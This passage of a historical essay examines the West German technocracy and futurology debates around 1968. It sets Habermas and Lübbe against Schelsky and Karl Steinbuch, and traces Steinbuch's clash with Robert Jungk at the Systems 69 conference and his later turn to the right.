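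According to Habermas, governments found a substitute in minimum welfare, secure jobs, stable incomes and the chance to rise by achievement, which schools now measured more than markets did. To keep these promises, they have to prevent breakdowns. Habermas took this point from the sociologist Claus Offe, who described a politics governed by ever new "avoidance imperatives". Preventing a recession is a technical task, and a finance ministry does not need a public debate to decide how much to spend. A debate might even get in the way, because citizens discussing unemployment may go on to ask why private owners decide about investment. The arrangement therefore works best if most people vote but leave practical questions alone. Schiller's *Globalsteuerung*, which West Germans judged mainly by whether the recovery came, fits this description well.

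But people need some reason to accept that they have so little to discuss, and Habermas found one in a second development. Since the late nineteenth century, industry and the state had organised research on a large scale. Much of the state's money went to military research, whose results passed into civilian production. Science became the most important productive force, and economic growth did come to depend on it. Technical progress therefore seems to follow its own logic and produce factual constraints that politicians have to obey. Anyone who believes this will find it natural that elections only decide which team of leaders runs the administration.

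The belief legitimates power because it presents choices that serve particular interests as neutral necessities. Habermas called it a "background ideology" and thought it harder to attack than its predecessors. Critics could challenge the older ideologies' promise of justice by pointing to the injustice around them, but the technocratic promise was of income and leisure, which many West Germans were getting.

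Habermas had little evidence that people held this belief. He admitted in a note that he knew of no empirical studies of how widespread it was and had to extrapolate from surveys on other subjects. Greven agreed with him that the technical state is an ideology but explained its appeal differently. He argued that those in charge present their decisions as the only appropriate ones, and that the great majority find that politics intervenes in their lives without their having a say. Greven's explanation assumes less, because people can feel powerless without holding any theory about technology.

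### What Habermas conceded to Schelsky

Habermas accepted much of Schelsky's description. He agreed that growth depends on scientific progress, that governments increasingly deal with technical tasks and that public debate loses its function as a result. He also thought that manipulation by administrators was replacing open authority, and that voters and consumers were guided less by norms and more by outside stimuli.

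Habermas denied that any of this followed from technology. He wrote that nobody had put the technocratic programme into practice anywhere, even in rudimentary form. Social interests still determined the direction, functions and speed of technical progress. Practical questions had not disappeared either; people had merely stopped discussing them in public. Schelsky thought that the rule of persons over persons was ending, but Habermas saw a form of rule that people no longer recognised as political.

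This answer is better than most of those in *Atomzeitalter* because it also explains why Schelsky's thesis seemed so plausible. A minister who calls wage restraint unavoidable may be right, as long as everyone takes the existing ownership of industry and export targets for granted. The claim is ideological because it leaves those arrangements out of the discussion.

The weak part of Habermas's argument is his account of the interests. He wrote that they define the social system so completely that they coincide with the interest in preserving it, which makes them almost impossible to identify. Krauch could at least point to the governments that ordered rockets. Greven later supplied the kind of cases Habermas's argument needs, including private car traffic, for which states provide enormous resources because of a mixture of social values and political decisions.

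Habermas also considered where the technocratic belief might lead. He picked out several items from the American futurologist Herman Kahn's list of probable inventions, including new surveillance techniques, drugs that alter mood and personality, and direct electronic stimulation of the brain. Planners could use these to control behaviour without persuading anyone to accept a norm. Habermas spoke of a "cybernetic" dream of societies that stabilise themselves as if by instinct, but did not claim that it was feasible. He thought planners under both capitalism and bureaucratic socialism wanted to control society in the same way as nature.

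Steinbuch's cybernetic state keeps a human steersman, so it is not this dream. But he hoped that one science would explain machines, organisms and societies, and Habermas thought that people who describe themselves in such terms lose sight of the difference between following a norm and reacting to a signal.

### Science as an instrument of leadership

Hermann Lübbe was much less worried. He was a philosopher and, in 1968, a state secretary in the North Rhine-Westphalian ministry of culture, so he knew both science and politics. In his Dortmund lecture, which Scholz published, he asked whether science was becoming a leading power in modern society and answered no. He argued that universities, research institutes and their administrations were not turning into bodies that could form a political will, and that science was becoming an instrument for those who already led.

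Lübbe knew that this sounded like the old doctrine that politicians choose ends and scientists supply means. He called that doctrine a simplification, because people can separate means from ends precisely only in limited technical contexts. His main example was the army, which a government keeps for political purposes. Maintaining it soon becomes one of the government's most important purposes, ties up its resources and changes its other aims. Scientific instruments can indirectly steer political leaders' goals in the same way. Lübbe still refused to call this power. Leaders may depend on experts, but he argued that the word would lose its precise political meaning if people applied it to everyone on whom the powerful depend.

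He was right that a king who depends on his doctor has not handed him the government. But the argument refutes only the older idea of technocracy, rule by experts, which Lübbe illustrated with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. Bacon's utopian island had monuments to inventors where Europe had statues of armed rulers on horseback. Schelsky had claimed that nobody would rule, scientists included. Lübbe's remarks about the army give that claim some support, since a state that arms because it already has an army is acting under a constraint of its own making.

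Lübbe and Habermas agreed that political power persists in a scientific age. Lübbe located it in the institutions that can make binding decisions, and it reassured him that these were still political. Habermas would have asked what those institutions allow the public to discuss. A parliament or ministry can fully control its scientists and still keep most questions out of public debate.

### Public control of energy in the three models

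Habermas's 1968 essay does not discuss Steinbuch, apart from the possible allusion to his title. Sorting Steinbuch's position by Habermas's models is therefore a reconstruction. A good case to try it on is Steinbuch's proposal for public control of energy, which he wanted so that energy would serve human needs. If the state took over the power companies and they earned a surplus of 300 million marks a year, it could serve human needs either by lowering household tariffs or by fitting filters to coal-fired stations so that people nearby breathe cleaner air.

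In the decisionistic model, a minister chooses lower tariffs, and engineers and accountants work out how to deliver them. Steinbuch's cybernetic state fits this model because its purposes come from outside the apparatus. But Steinbuch did not think ends were beyond reason. He set three requirements for future values, and a strict decisionist would not have accepted that such tests could justify a choice of values.

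In the technocratic model, health experts and economists calculate whether filters or lower tariffs would do more good, and the government does what they recommend. Steinbuch came close to this when he ranked experts above tradition on questions of value, and closer still when he made the computer the test of rational thinking. His case for public control has the same form, because he called such control unavoidable in the long run, which would usually leave voters nothing to decide.

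In *Technokratie. Politische und wirtschaftliche Schicksale einer philosophischen Idee*, Lübbe (1998) later described a socialist version of this thought. He defined technocracy as the abolition of politics through the rule of factual laws, and found the idea in Lenin's saying that communism was Soviet power plus electricity. Electricity stood for an abundance so great that distributing goods would cease to be a political problem. Steinbuch's argument for public control rests on need and does not require abundance. This difference matters in the case of the 300 million marks, because people would still have to argue over the surplus after the private owners had gone.

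In the pragmatistic model, argument changes what people want. The power company publishes its figures, and households that wanted the whole surplus for lower tariffs learn that three old stations cause most of the smoke. Filters for these three would cost 80 million marks a year. The households settle for tariff cuts of 220 million, while people who live near the stations press the engineers to develop a cheaper filter. Steinbuch's statement that all have a right to take part fits this model, as does his call for social utopias that people could test in public.

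Steinbuch's model of the cybernetic state lacks this feedback from results to goals, which is strange because feedback was his subject as a cyberneticist. The public utopias would have supplied it, but he did not connect them to any decision.

### Whether "people set the goals" is enough

Steinbuch described no forum in which people would set the goals, so the phrase alone is not enough to answer Habermas's criticism. The technocratic belief is compatible with regular elections, since a government could announce that the voters had chosen prosperity and treat everything else, including the ownership of the power stations, as a technical matter. Habermas complained that public debate covered what people want in order to live, but not how they would want to live if they found out how they could. Without a forum, the goals would probably come from whoever already ran the ministries, or from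 the experts who drew up the options. Even a wise goal set this way would not be the people's own, because on Habermas's account a norm binds people only if they recognise it themselves.

Steinbuch's best reply starts from his view that everyone who has to suffer under wrong decisions has a right to take part, and from his wish for more critical citizens. He could also have pointed to the energy proposal. Habermas held that late capitalism keeps the private use of capital out of public discussion, but Steinbuch had attacked the private management of energy in a book for general readers, which a mere spokesman for the background ideology would not have done.

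Habermas called for public, unrestricted discussion, free of domination, at every level where people form a political will. Steinbuch could have added that Habermas described no forum for this either, since Habermas did not say who would take part or how a discussion would end when a decision was due. For the time being, Habermas placed his hopes in protesting students, whom higher incomes could not buy off because they were already privileged. He noted that relatively many of them came from the social sciences and the historical and literary disciplines, close to the milieu Steinbuch blamed for the *Hinterwelt*.

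Still, Habermas offered a way to test any forum by checking whether those affected may question everything, including the standards by which the experts judge. Steinbuch passes this test on the ownership of energy. He does worse on the experts' standards, since he kept laypeople's expectations out of the core of futurology and wanted values that a computer could process. A resident near one of the old power stations could have told his planners that she wanted cleaner air, but she would have had a harder time telling them that their way of comparing clean air with cheap electricity was wrong.

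## The dispute over whether Steinbuch was a technocrat, from 1968 on

In the spring of 1968 two readers of *Falsch programmiert* reached opposite conclusions about its author. Gunther Heyder reviewed it in May for the *Gewerkschaftliche Monatshefte*, the monthly of the West German trade union federation. He grouped Steinbuch with the sociologist Richard Behrendt and the political scientist Ossip K. Flechtheim, who also wanted planning to cover the development of human communities as well as technology. Heyder noted with approval that Steinbuch declared himself a democratic socialist, and ended by calling Steinbuch a steersman who had set the course more or less correctly.

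The other reader, Robert Jungk, refused Steinbuch's request to review the book for the weekly *Die Zeit*. Seefried reports from their letters that Jungk told Steinbuch the book's picture of human beings was narrow and, in Marcuse's word, "one-dimensional", and that such people could never design a more humane society. He supported the demands of the last chapter but thought they contradicted the rest. Jungk was a little unfair, since Steinbuch had admitted that reason cannot console anyone or replace faith. But Steinbuch left what reason cannot do to private life and religion, while Jungk wanted imagination to count in politics.

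In the title of a later article on the future of futurology, Heyder asked whether the field served democracy or technocracy, a question he had not raised in his review. He had once praised Steinbuch and Flechtheim together, but they ended up on opposite sides of this question.

### Systems 69

Steinbuch, Flechtheim and Jungk at first belonged to the same organisation, the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen (Society for Questions of the Future), which a group of industrialists, scientists and writers founded in December 1967. Steinbuch and Flechtheim sat on its board, while Jungk joined its action committee and planned a journal with Steinbuch. The chairman, Werner Holste, came from the engineering company DEMAG and soon became head of research at Volkswagen, which promised the society a large donation. In 1969 Holste helped set up a separate institute where companies would pay for technological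 forecasts. Most of the action committee learned of the plan only when it was public or nearly so. Flechtheim complained that futurology in Germany seemed to be turning into a matter for industry, bureaucracy and technocracy.

Steinbuch's conference, Systems 69, took place in November 1969 on the Munich trade fair grounds, with about 750 participants from industry, 250 scientists and 50 civil servants. Admission cost 145 marks. Siemens, IBM and other companies exhibited new technology. According to Seefried, Steinbuch wanted to inform the public, and above all those responsible for planning, about "foreseeable technical progress". Faulty microphones and slide projectors disrupted the proceedings. In his own lecture, Steinbuch repeated his forecasts of learning machines and information banks and his warning about accelerating progress, which he now compared to a chain reaction.

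Steinbuch had allowed other views on the programme. Helmut Krauch and his colleague Horst Rittel argued there that citizens should help to set the goals of research and urban planning. But the lectures left little time for discussion, and students in the audience objected, including some from the Technische Universität in Berlin, where Jungk taught. They wanted to discuss the social consequences of technology and complained that an elite was presenting its own ideas of the future as the only possible ones.

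Steinbuch replied that other events would deal with other aspects, and that a systems analysis of technical progress already included its "social and technical boundary conditions". Engineers use "boundary conditions" to mean the circumstances they must take as given when solving a problem. The students were asking what technology would do to society, and Steinbuch's answer treated society as one of the givens. He then had one of the students' microphones switched off. Part of the audience sided with the students, and about eighty people left to write leaflets and questions, some of them working in a nearby beer cellar.

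### Knowledge before criticism

Steinbuch justified himself with the maxim that people need to understand the technical facts before they discuss the political and social consequences of technical progress. His opponents called this a dangerous, autocratic ideology that relied on supposed factual constraints.

The maxim has some merit. People who do not know what a data bank can store will worry about the wrong things, and Habermas too had argued that knowledge of means changes what people want. But the protesters' questions were hardly ignorant. They asked whether the planned data banks might lead to rule by those who controlled the information, and whether data processors should swear something like the Hippocratic oath. To ask this, they had to know that the machines would hold information about people and that somebody would decide who could see it, but not how the circuits worked. Steinbuch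 had been predicting information banks for years and should have had an answer ready.

The maxim also conflicts with *Falsch programmiert*, in which Steinbuch had claimed a right to take part in decisions for everyone who suffers when those decisions go wrong. He could have reconciled the two by saying that citizens have this right but ought to inform themselves before they use it. Somebody would then have to judge when they had learnt enough, and in Munich the chairman of the conference made that judgement.

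Experts also know less about the future than the maxim implies. In May 1969 Gyssling, in *Notwendigkeit und Grenzen der Zukunftsforschung*, pointed out that the best doctors of 1870 could not have named X-rays as the most important medical discovery of the next thirty years. Steinbuch usually answered that technical innovations take a long time and are therefore comparatively easy to forecast. One of the books Gyssling reviewed partly supports Steinbuch. Its author, Arnold Buchholz, put the average time between an invention and its practical use at fourteen years, and thought at least another five would pass before it affected people's lives. An engineer who knew the inventions of 1969 might therefore have had a fair idea of everyday technology in 1988, but he would have had no such advantage in deciding which of those inventions deserved public money. Gyssling considered goals and norms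 decisive for planning, and observed that people who all want peace and prosperity disagree about what the words mean. The students were disputing goals, and Steinbuch's knowledge of circuits did not give him the authority to settle that dispute.

### What the critics offered instead

In *Atomzeitalter*, Claus Koch had attacked all futurology as "unrestrained technicism" that served a technocratic administration of politics. Jungk wanted to rescue part of the field. In an interview around New Year 1970, he distinguished his own critical futurology from a conservative one that looked for technical solutions to social problems. He thought the conservatives, with industry's support, were propping up a system of rule responsible for much of the world's disorder and cruelty. A circle around him and Flechtheim later used the term "establishment futurology" for long-range planning by military and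 industrial strategists who wanted to stabilise the existing order.

The attendance figures from Munich lend this charge some support, as does Holste's view that futurology should help companies grow. But companies were lukewarm about futurology, even though it was supposedly their own science. Holste had hoped for an annual budget of ten to fifteen million marks for his institute, which started in 1970 with little more than one million and closed at the end of 1973. The head of the chemical company BASF said his firm did not need outsiders to tell it what to do in future. The charge is largely right about who paid for futurology, but it explains Steinbuch's opinions less well, since he called for public control of energy and raw materials.

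Flechtheim had coined the word "futurology" during his American exile in the 1940s. He wanted a science that combined statistics with interpretation and openly served peace, freedom and justice. By 1972–73 the circle around him and Jungk was promising a futurology based on people's "true needs", in the tradition of Marx. This has the same weakness as Steinbuch's future value system, because somebody has to decide which needs are true. The television journalist Rüdiger Proske, a Social Democrat and until then Jungk's friend, considered the whole direction "neo-Marxist/totalitarian". That fits badly with Flechtheim's writing of the time. Flechtheim (1970) doubted that the West's pluralism was a disadvantage, even though the Communist East had a more uniform vision of the future.

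The critics also had more in common with Steinbuch than their tone suggests. zur debatte's *Frage Zukunft* (2017) describes the cyberneticists' hope of steering the future with models. Jungk was attracted to this hope in the mid-1960s, and he wanted planners to learn cybernetics. Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher who contributed to Jungk's book series, wanted a social cybernetics of his own. Jungk also expected the scientific and technical intelligentsia to matter more than the workers in changing society. Ferber had called this group's claim to political leadership technocracy.

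Jungk even held a version of Steinbuch's maxim. He wrote that millions of people would have to become planners to some extent if they were to have a say, and he borrowed from the sociologist Karl Mannheim the idea that a society should deliberately form the best types of human being. Seefried objects that Jungk never explained who would educate the planners or how much freedom individuals would keep. Jungk and Steinbuch both tied participation to knowledge and wanted to change education accordingly. Jungk's reason was that debates about the future would otherwise become quarrels among experts, whereas Steinbuch, in Munich, used the public's lack of knowledge as a reason to put the debate off.

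### A warning system and a television experiment

Two projects of these years show what computers might have done in a cybernetic state. The first came from the Zentrum Berlin für Zukunftsforschung, a research centre in whose name Steinbuch had also held the Munich conference. One of its leading members, the engineer Heinz-Hermann Koelle, designed a "warning system" for West Berlin that would describe the city's condition by measurable indicators. Politicians would set a target and a threshold for each indicator, and the system would signal when one was about to cross its threshold. Koelle thought he could even break down the governing mayor's policy statement into variables and enter them as goals.

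This is close to Steinbuch's model, in which people set the goals and a machine monitors them. In practice, a handful of politicians set the goals. Koelle's diagram of a modern decision process includes the state and its "wishes" but no citizens. The city withdrew its funding in 1972, and the federal government did so by 1974. Seefried attributes this mainly to the planners' belief that they could quantify political problems completely, and to a technical language that officials did not share.

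Krauch, who had told Schelsky in 1961 that political forces drive technology, started from the citizens. In 1967 he worked in Berkeley with the philosopher and systems scientist C. West Churchman, who wanted to democratise planning. There Krauch developed a procedure he called "organised conflict", in which politicians, experts, representatives of interest groups and ordinary citizens would argue about a set question while an audience continually rated their arguments and could intervene. He tried it on a Berkeley radio station. In 1971 the West German broadcaster WDR tested a television version, called ORAKEL, in three programmes. Viewers telephoned in their opinions and a computer counted them, but the data had to be put on punched cards first, so the results came too late to influence the discussion.

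Krauch described the scheme in his book *Computer-Demokratie* (1972), which Jungk reviewed enthusiastically. He thought citizens would learn by taking part, and that they would then experience technical civilisation less as an alien factual constraint. ORAKEL supplied some of what the cybernetic state lacked by letting viewers respond to the experts. But it gave them no power, because the organisers chose the question beforehand and no government had to act on the answers.

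Another of Krauch's experiments, from 1969–70, is a better test of Steinbuch's maxim than anything that happened in Munich. He asked officials from the research ministry and a group of students to rank the government's research programmes. Both groups heard a presentation of the main programmes, rated their usefulness and chances of success, and discussed them before ranking them. To the researchers' surprise, the rankings hardly differed. Both groups preferred data processing, teaching and medicine to military and space research, although the government had different spending priorities.

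The students, who had been briefed for the experiment, set much the same priorities as the officials, who worked on research policy professionally. This suggests that a good briefing may be enough for people to take part, although the experiment does not prove that either group was right, and students are not a cross-section of the population. Krauch also saw a danger in the participants' belief that the most heavily funded programmes, such as nuclear energy, were the most likely to succeed. If voters think the same way, a government can create confidence in a technology just by spending heavily on it.

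### Steinbuch's turn to the right

Steinbuch blamed the bad press after Munich on the "primitive machine-breaking" of Jungk and the students, and pressed the society to get rid of Jungk. At its meeting in February 1970, Jungk agreed to give up his place on the action committee. During a break, he took from a colleague's papers a letter in which Steinbuch had called for Jungk's "amputation", and he passed it to the press. In March he resigned from the society, protesting against a futurology that shut out laypeople and obeyed powerful elites. This was a fair complaint about Munich, although Jungk's theft of the letter made him a less than ideal person to make it.

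In *Die Welt*, Steinbuch published an appeal to save futurology from the neo-Marxists. In it he counted himself among the "technocrats", meaning scientists and engineers who apply their expertise and look for solutions in systems analysis and technical progress. The word was an insult, but he used it for competent people. He was not claiming that engineers should govern, as Veblen had proposed, or that the facts left nothing to decide. Still, he wanted the public to learn the technical facts before it criticised, so he should have seen why others took the word more literally.

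Steinbuch accused his opponents of practicing a "wish-list futurology" without asking whether the wishes could come true. Less than two years earlier, he had also called for research on desirable futures, although he had always wanted it combined with sober calculation. He also compared the neo-Marxists to the Nazis. As a former Nazi Party member, he might have been more careful with that comparison, which drew a bitter reply in *Die Zeit*.

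Steinbuch then gradually withdrew from futurology. He publicly renounced the Social Democrats, perhaps partly because they had not made him a minister in 1969, and moved towards the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party. In 1973 he published *Kurskorrektur* ("Course Correction"), and he later supported the New Right. Seefried doubts that his convictions had changed much. She thinks the CSU combined enthusiasm for technology with conservative values, as he basically had since the 1960s.

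She is probably right about experts and planning. The appeal in *Die Welt* shows the same trust in systems analysis as his earlier writings, but drops the language of participation he had adopted around 1968. Her explanation does not account for his economic views, however, which seem to have changed along with his allies. He could hardly have felt at home in the CSU without dropping his demand for public control of key industries or keeping quiet about it.

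The turn brought Steinbuch closer to Schelsky in politics than in theory. Both now opposed Jungk's side. Schelsky had attacked Jungk's book series in 1966 as an ideology of rationality, and Steinbuch accused Jungk's side of preaching salvation. But Schelsky had also been warning against people like Steinbuch, who expected applied science to guide society. Steinbuch's maxim would nevertheless move society some way towards the technical state. If only people with technical insight may discuss the consequences of technology, everyone else can do little more than accept the result, which is roughly the role Schelsky had predicted for citizens.

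### How historians place him

Seefried groups Steinbuch with Herman Kahn among the futurologists she calls "empirical-positivist". Both came from physics and accepted only what researchers could observe or calculate. They had a mechanistic picture of human beings and great confidence in forecasts, but gave little thought to how to test statements about the future. Both wrote for a large public and combined enthusiasm for technology with conservative worries about culture.

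The pairing of Kahn and Steinbuch suits their methods well but their politics in 1968 less well. Kahn took the existing social order for granted, while Steinbuch wanted to take important industries out of private control. Steinbuch, a professor, also believed that academic knowledge would become much more important in future. That idea amused Kahn, who said that only professors believed it. Seefried herself considers Kahn the more pragmatic of the two and finds something ideological in Steinbuch's fixation on technology.

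Hahn had already grouped the two men together in 2006 as "established futurology" and contrasted them with the critical futurologists. Flechtheim's circle had used almost the same name for its enemies. Historians have good reason to use such categories, because the participants did split along these lines. But the categories favour the side that invented them, and they leave no obvious place for Krauch, a natural scientist who used computers and systems analysis to give citizens a say.

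Seefried also assigns Steinbuch to technocratic conservatism, where others have placed Schelsky. She traces his trust in cybernetics partly to the collapse of 1945, after which it offered him a way of ordering the world that seemed politically clean. Anton Guhl's more recent research on the young Steinbuch's attitude to the war makes this explanation more plausible, since he had a past to distance himself from. The explanation is still a conjecture about his motives, and even if correct, it would not make his arguments better or worse.

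Eberspächer (2017) writes in *Robert Jungk* that historians of the period still have trouble classifying Jungk, too. Eberspächer also holds him partly responsible for futures research never gaining a broad base in the German-speaking countries. Steinbuch must share the blame, since his quarrel with Jungk caused the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen to lose its best-known members within about two years of its founding.
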